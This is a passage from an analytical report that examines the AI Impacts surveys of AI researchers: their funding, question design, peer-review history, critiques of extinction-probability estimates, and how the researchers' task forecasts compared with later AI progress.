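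In the October 2025 FAQ, Grace agrees that funding is a reasonable concern in general but thinks it unlikely to matter here. Grace's first reason is that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little need to please anyone. This is a decent answer to the idea that funders pressure AI Impacts. But the funders named in the papers and the press all support work on AI risk or promote effective altruism. Money may be easy to find because they like the questions AI Impacts asks, in which case they would have no need to apply pressure.

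The second reason is that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, to increase the response rate and so reduce bias. Grace says it would be "weird" to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to put it back. At $50 each, paying all 2,778 respondents would cost about 40% of Open Philanthropy's survey grant (own calculation). Grace concedes that a team that only wanted to look unbiased might also pay people, but rejects this explanation after watching the team make its decisions. Even if payment reduces bias in who answers, it does not affect the questions they are asked.

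### Where a motive could matter

The funders' motives are weak evidence about the survey's quality because the questions and anonymised answers are public. Anyone who suspects a loaded question or a wrong calculation can check for it, as Adamczewski did for the analysis of the timing questions, and any flaw they find matters regardless of who paid for the survey.

AI Impacts has also published much that doesn't support an alarmist view. The abstract of the first survey paper, by Grace and colleagues, doesn't mention extinction. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and both versions of the later paper include this finding in the abstract.

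Public data can't show what people would have said to questions AI Impacts didn't ask, though, so the team's interests could have the most influence on the choice of questions. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues explain that they chose how many people would get each question partly by its importance. In 2023, 95% of respondents answered a direct question about extinction, while 48% (own calculation) rated eleven scenarios, including misinformation, inequality and biased AI systems. AI Impacts evidently gave extinction priority, as one would expect given its backers.

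But the 2023 survey did ask about the problems that van Erven considered more urgent. AI Impacts points out in its FAQ that the half of respondents who got the scenarios saw them before any mention of extinction. Their answers support van Erven's priorities to some extent: 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 79% thought the same of the manipulation of public opinion, and 71% of worsening inequality. AI Impacts added the scenarios in 2023 but hasn't said that criticism prompted them.

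Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab poll that asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". In that poll, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% were pessimistic (own calculation from the separate categories). Similarly, 68% in AI Impacts' survey thought good outcomes more likely, so its respondents don't seem unusually gloomy. But nearly half of that 68% also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so a poll that asked them only about optimism would have made them seem less worried.

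### Publication as an answer to doubts about rigour

Some critics have treated the survey as too poor for an academic journal. All three waves with published results have now appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, though the two later ones took some time to appear there.

| Wave | First full release of results | Journal publication | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Preprint, 2017 | July 2018 | Not reported |
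| 2022 | Web page, August 2022 | October 2025 | Not reported |
| 2023 | Preprint, January 2024 | October 2025 | Yes |

In the FAQ, AI Impacts argues that the 2018 publication meant the method of the later, nearly identical surveys "had essentially been peer reviewed". This is reasonable for the sampling, the two ways of asking about dates and the averaging, but not for the direct extinction questions, which AI Impacts added in 2022, after the first paper was reviewed. The journal also labelled the 2018 article a "Viewpoint", which doesn't suggest an ordinary research paper.

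The 2022 results had the weakest documentation. AI Impacts published them on 4 August, one day after it stopped accepting responses. The results page linked to the anonymised data, but a promised list of changed questions was still "forthcoming" when the team updated the page in May 2023. Press coverage that spring relied mainly on this page and on an announcement that Grace later called "terse".

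AI Impacts did much better in 2023. The team preregistered the survey and its analysis, and the University of Bonn's ethics committee approved the project. Grace and colleagues also published the anonymised answers and how many people had seen and answered each question.

Preregistration makes it harder to choose a method after seeing which one gives the most striking result, but a team can preregister a loaded question. Ethics approval mainly concerns the treatment of participants. The public data and the code that Adamczewski released later are the most useful to a sceptic. AI Impacts hasn't said that it took any of these steps in response to criticism.

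In the journal version, Grace and colleagues describe the ethics approval as covering a two-wave project, but in the preprint they mention it only for the 2023 survey. The approval number, 248/23-EP, suggests a date in 2023, after the 2022 wave had finished.

Grace defends releasing results before peer review, arguing that publication is "costly and slow" and that survey results about AI are more interesting when new. Early release makes sense because these forecasts date quickly. Most of the 21 months between preprint and publication passed before the journal received the paper on 10 May 2025, about sixteen months after the preprint (own calculation). The journal accepted it 90 days later, so slow review there was not the main reason for the wait. An earlier submission to another journal could account for some of the sixteen months.

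### From preprint to journal article

The title stayed the same, but the claims in the abstract became more modest. Grace and colleagues removed the preprint abstract's opening phrase, "In the largest survey of its kind", from the journal version. They kept a similar claim in the introduction, where they still describe the 2023 survey as the largest "to date" to their knowledge. By then O'Donovan and colleagues had run a larger survey, as Grace acknowledged in the FAQ that same month.

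The new abstract mentions human extinction once instead of twice. It no longer reports that researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, and it has two new sentences about bias, including the overstated one about similar response rates. In the body, "the alignment problem" became "a key concern with highly advanced AI", a more neutral name for Stuart Russell's argument. This would have pleased some critics, but Grace and colleagues don't say who prompted it.

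The limitations section is similar in the preprint and the journal version, but the journal version has more detail on participation. Grace and colleagues added the completion rates for both waves and the reasons for paying people. They also drew a more cautious conclusion from the small share of respondents who had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI (7.6%) or its social impacts (10.3%). The preprint says these figures "would seem to rule out" the possibility that many respondents had an ideological interest in the subject. The main text of the journal version says only that they "count against" it, although the stronger wording remains in an appendix.

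The revision fixed some mistakes. The preprint repeats one paragraph and states that all but four of the 39 tasks had at least even odds of being feasible within ten years, then lists six exceptions. The journal version has "all but six". But both versions have "greater than 10%" where they should have "at least 10%", and both include the table with the impossible 71% for people who had thought a lot about AI's impacts. Peer review is therefore some evidence of quality, but it doesn't guarantee that the numbers are right.

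The journal version also omits a useful table in which Grace and colleagues had given the mean answers to the direct extinction questions in both waves. The mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the mean for the loss-of-control version fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. Both hardly changed, while the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. This makes it harder to interpret the drop in "extremely bad" outcomes as a sign that researchers had become less worried about extinction.

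## Whether researchers' forecasts deserve weight

Peer review and open data can show that AI Impacts reported its respondents' opinions correctly, but not that those opinions are reliable forecasts. People qualify for the survey by publishing AI research, and someone can be excellent at that without being able to predict what the field will do in twenty years, let alone how it will affect humanity.

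### Numbers without a model

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They describe the AI Impacts survey as an attempt to get a better estimate by combining many people's guesses. They conclude that surveying researchers and presenting aggregate numbers "is misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers".

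They argue that a probability deserves no weight unless the forecaster can justify it. Insurers can justify theirs with records of past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to calculate how large an impact would be catastrophic. Nothing in the historical record resembles extinction caused by AI, and no theory connects technical progress and governance to whether it happens.

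Forecasters without data or a theory can still point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no realistic record could reveal whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a number below 1%. This person might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold and still have an almost perfect record. If the floor is ε, the number of forecasts needed to expose the error is roughly

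$$N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} \ \text{(logarithmic score)} \qquad N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^6} \ \text{(Brier score)}$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With a floor of 1%, the result is a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier score.

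Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule, or three or four thousand with a floor of 5% (own calculation). The conclusion still holds, because AI Impacts asks each respondent about four narrow tasks, far fewer than even the smallest of these numbers.

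Narayanan and Kapoor argue that averaging the estimates doesn't make them reliable, because it removes only the errors that people don't share. They suspect that AI researchers share a large one. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to enter the field, and anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful will reasonably see some chance of disaster. This selection happens before AI Impacts sends any invitations, so a 100% response rate would not remove it.

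Narayanan and Kapoor end with a political argument that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons, and that "the median researcher said 5%" isn't much of a reason. They consider only the ways in which forecasters might exaggerate the risk because the people who cite high estimates are the ones asking for restrictions. But the essay also predicts that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument, and it is hard to see how that prediction could meet Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard.

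### What AI Impacts concedes

AI Impacts had already accepted much of this. In the January 2024 preprint, six months before the essay, Grace and colleagues described their participants as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and wrote that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. The journal version has a section headed "Forecasting Is Hard, Even for Experts", which cites evidence that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly. Grace and colleagues still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make educated guesses, and they note that averages of many noisy guesses have worked well in other contexts. For averaging to work, the errors must be mostly independent, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they are.

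AI Impacts addresses the objection in the October 2025 FAQ without naming anyone who has made it. Grace gives two reasons to listen to researchers even if their forecasts are unreliable. One is that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be very reassuring if true. Grace gives no example, but the journal paper cites a good one, Oren Etzioni's 2016 article "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

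The survey refutes the claim that no one in the field is worried. It needs very little accuracy to do so, because a sizeable worried minority is enough, and that finding would hold even with a fair amount of selection in who responds. Newer evidence also supports this. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 wave, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster (own calculation from the separate categories). The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether opinion has changed.

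Researchers can be worried for bad reasons. Grace treats their answers as grounds for a serious investigation, and the answers can't support much more than that.

Grace's other reason is that policy already rests on guesses. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be better than the decision-maker's unstated one. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist, but it doesn't settle their own example of whether to restrict the open release of AI models, because allowing release also relies on a guess about benefits and harms.

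Using models instead of judgement doesn't help much either. Grace and colleagues list several model-based forecasts of human-level or transformative AI, with median dates ranging from 2052, for a model based on the brain's computing power, to after the year 3000. Excluding AI Impacts' own, the forecasts they list that rely mainly on judgement fall between 2031 and 2060. The models make their assumptions easier to inspect, but they have not produced agreement.

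The practical disagreement is smaller than the essay's title suggests. Grace calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and thinks further analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting when AI will reach particular milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on those. AI Impacts has been collecting such forecasts since 2016.

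### The 2016 forecasts after six and a half years

Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks from the first wave. Levermore worked at Rethink Priorities, but AI Impacts hosts the analysis, and two co-authors of the later survey papers commented on a draft. Levermore checked which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 and compared the results with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, because a top lab may need up to a year to achieve a feasible task.

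By Levermore's count, AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, and the respondents had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better and answering 50% to everything would give 0.25. Levermore also recalculated the score with everyone's predicted waiting times lengthened or shortened by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5. Every change made the score worse, with results between 0.24 and 0.29. Levermore concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job".

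That is a little generous. A forecaster who gave each of the 32 tasks a 28% chance, and so also expected 9 successes, would have scored 0.22 (own calculation). The respondents therefore got the overall pace about right, but their score is little evidence that they knew which tasks AI would achieve first. Levermore's method is partly responsible, since it rounded most forecasts down to 10% or 50%. A simple count is more favorable to the respondents, as AI had achieved four of the eight tasks to which they gave at least even odds and six of the other 24 (own count).

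The tests with longer and shorter waiting times are also fragile. By this report's tally, five of the seven tasks counted as 50% forecasts had a median of 5 or 5.5 years, right at the cut-off. Lengthening every wait by a fifth moves all five past it.

Respondents tended to underestimate AI progress in text and coding and overestimate it in games and robotics. For example, they gave at least even odds that AI would play Angry Birds at a superhuman level, and at least even odds that it would fold laundry as well as a person. Levermore judged that neither had happened.

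### Tasks from the 2023 survey

Many of the old tasks were still on the list in October 2023, including all ten that Levermore had judged complete. The fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey, so even a finished task gets a forecast date in the future.

This complicates one of the journal paper's findings. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the first wave, 15 had moved to a later date. Some of that shift reflects real delay, but some is automatic. In 2016, the median respondent given fixed probabilities expected AI to have even odds of winning the World Series of Poker within three years, or by 2019, so any forecast made in 2023 had to be later.

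Mathematics is a much more interesting test, because respondents thought AI would take so long to do the tasks. The mathematics outcomes below come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which reviews how various groups' forecasts have fared. The tasks appear in the papers' own words or short labels, and the dates in brackets are this report's own calculations.

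| Task in the 2023 survey | Combined forecast for a 50% chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a Millennium Prize problem or similar "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" | 27 years (2050) | OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
| "Prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today" | 22 years (2045) | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |
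| "Win Putnam Math Competition" | Within 10 years (2033) | Almost certainly feasible by September 2026 |
| "Transcribe speech" | Within 10 years (2033) | Achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore |
| "Simple Python code given spec and examples" | Within 10 years (2033) | Achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore |
| "Answer factoid questions with web" | Within 10 years (2033) | Achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore |

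The Putnam entry is an inference from AI's results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. AI could answer 94% of its questions by September 2026, and the Putnam is a contest for undergraduates. The entry on publishable theorems needs a qualification, because Levermore's label for the task, "Prove and generate top theorems", requires AI to come up with the theorems as well. Solving problems that mathematicians had already posed clearly counts as proving top theorems but may not count as generating them.

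Even so, respondents expected these two tasks to take AI the longest of all 39, and AI completed them within about three years. The Navier–Stokes solution came 24 years earlier than forecast (own calculation).

The abstract of the 2023 paper also lists three milestones with at least even odds by 2028: building a payment processing site from scratch, imitating a popular musician's new song, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model. None of these can count as late yet, and we wouldn't learn much if they arrived a year or two early, because a 50% chance by 2028 allows a substantial chance by 2026.

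Grace and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. (The 20 is approximate because the two mathematics forecasts are five years apart.) This expectation was wrong regardless of how good AI is at writing novels. Even if AI could have written a bestseller on the day of the 2023 survey, a 20-year gap would put the mathematics in 2043.

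The next survey's forecast was no more accurate. Todd reports that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind. Todd links to a results file on AI Impacts' website, and its address suggests that AI Impacts uploaded it in September 2026. So AI Impacts has released at least part of the long-delayed fourth wave, and its newest figures now date from December 2024 rather than October 2023. If Todd's date is comparable with the 2023 forecast, researchers had moved the milestone four years further away (own calculation). Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, between the two surveys.

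A 50% date leaves room for earlier success. If the chance of success were the same every year, a 27-year median would imply about a 7% chance within the first three years (own calculation), and a long list of tasks should include a few surprises of that size. Todd, who had been more bullish than most forecasters, put the chance of a Millennium problem being solved by December 2027 at 7%. The two mathematics tasks also depend on much the same abilities, so they are closer to one large surprise than two.

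### Experts against professional forecasters

If AI researchers are poor forecasters, the obvious alternative is to ask people who forecast well. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who must use extinction estimates should prefer those of "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. In the tournament run by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters gave far lower estimates than AI experts did.

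Todd finds that, over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated the speed of AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

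Most of Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Todd admits hedging between the faster trend that began in 2024 and a return to the older, slower one, while AI stayed on the faster trend.

Most of the questions in the review depend on that same trend. Someone who was wrong about it would have been wrong about FrontierMath, programming benchmarks and revenue together, so the number of misses exaggerates how much evidence there is. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

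The gap between the groups may already have closed. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports both groups' forecasts of the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by the evaluator METR. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April, the month the survey opened.

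These experts are not the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, and 18 months is a short period for comparing forecasts. But the results give little support to the idea that general forecasting skill is more useful than knowledge of the field for predicting how fast AI will improve.

### What early arrivals can settle

Milestones that arrive early count against the fixed-years framing, which gives later dates, but not very heavily. Suppose the median forecast for some task had been 18 years under one framing and 36 under the other. With a constant chance each year, success within three years would be about twice as likely under the earlier forecast (own calculation). Two-to-one evidence from what is really one surprise doesn't settle which framing is better, and both halves of the sample would have been far off. Levermore's results also lean against the fixed-years framing, since the 2016 answers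 given under fixed probabilities were about right for near-term tasks and longer waits fitted worse.

Levermore couldn't score the fixed-years answers from 2016, because the shortest period they covered was ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, so a better test is now possible. For producing a top-40 pop song, the median respondent given fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance within ten years, while the median respondent given fixed years put the chance at 27.5%. Somebody could decide which of the 32 tasks AI had mastered by the summer of 2026 and compare the two sets of answers directly, without fitting curves.

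The mathematics results count more heavily against the idea that researchers at least know the order in which AI will master tasks. Respondents agreed that research mathematics would come last, whichever framing they saw. This shows that they shared a view of what is hard for machines, but that view was wrong about mathematics.

Shifting the HLMI date by a similar amount would be a mistake, because that date depends on the slowest task, while early arrivals are evidence about the fastest. Success at Navier–Stokes is weak evidence of when a robot will be able to wire a house, for which the 2023 forecast was 17 years. The HLMI forecast of 2047 could still be too early, or much too late if AI that does mathematics also speeds up work on everything else. The record also doesn't show whether asking about tasks or occupations produces better forecasts, because neither HLMI nor FAOL has arrived.

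None of this bears on the extinction figures either. Even if AI experts have beaten superforecasters on timing, that is no reason to put more trust in their higher estimates of extinction risk. For the question about long-run impact, respondents assume that HLMI exists and judge only how good or bad the result will be, and a researcher could get every date right without knowing that.
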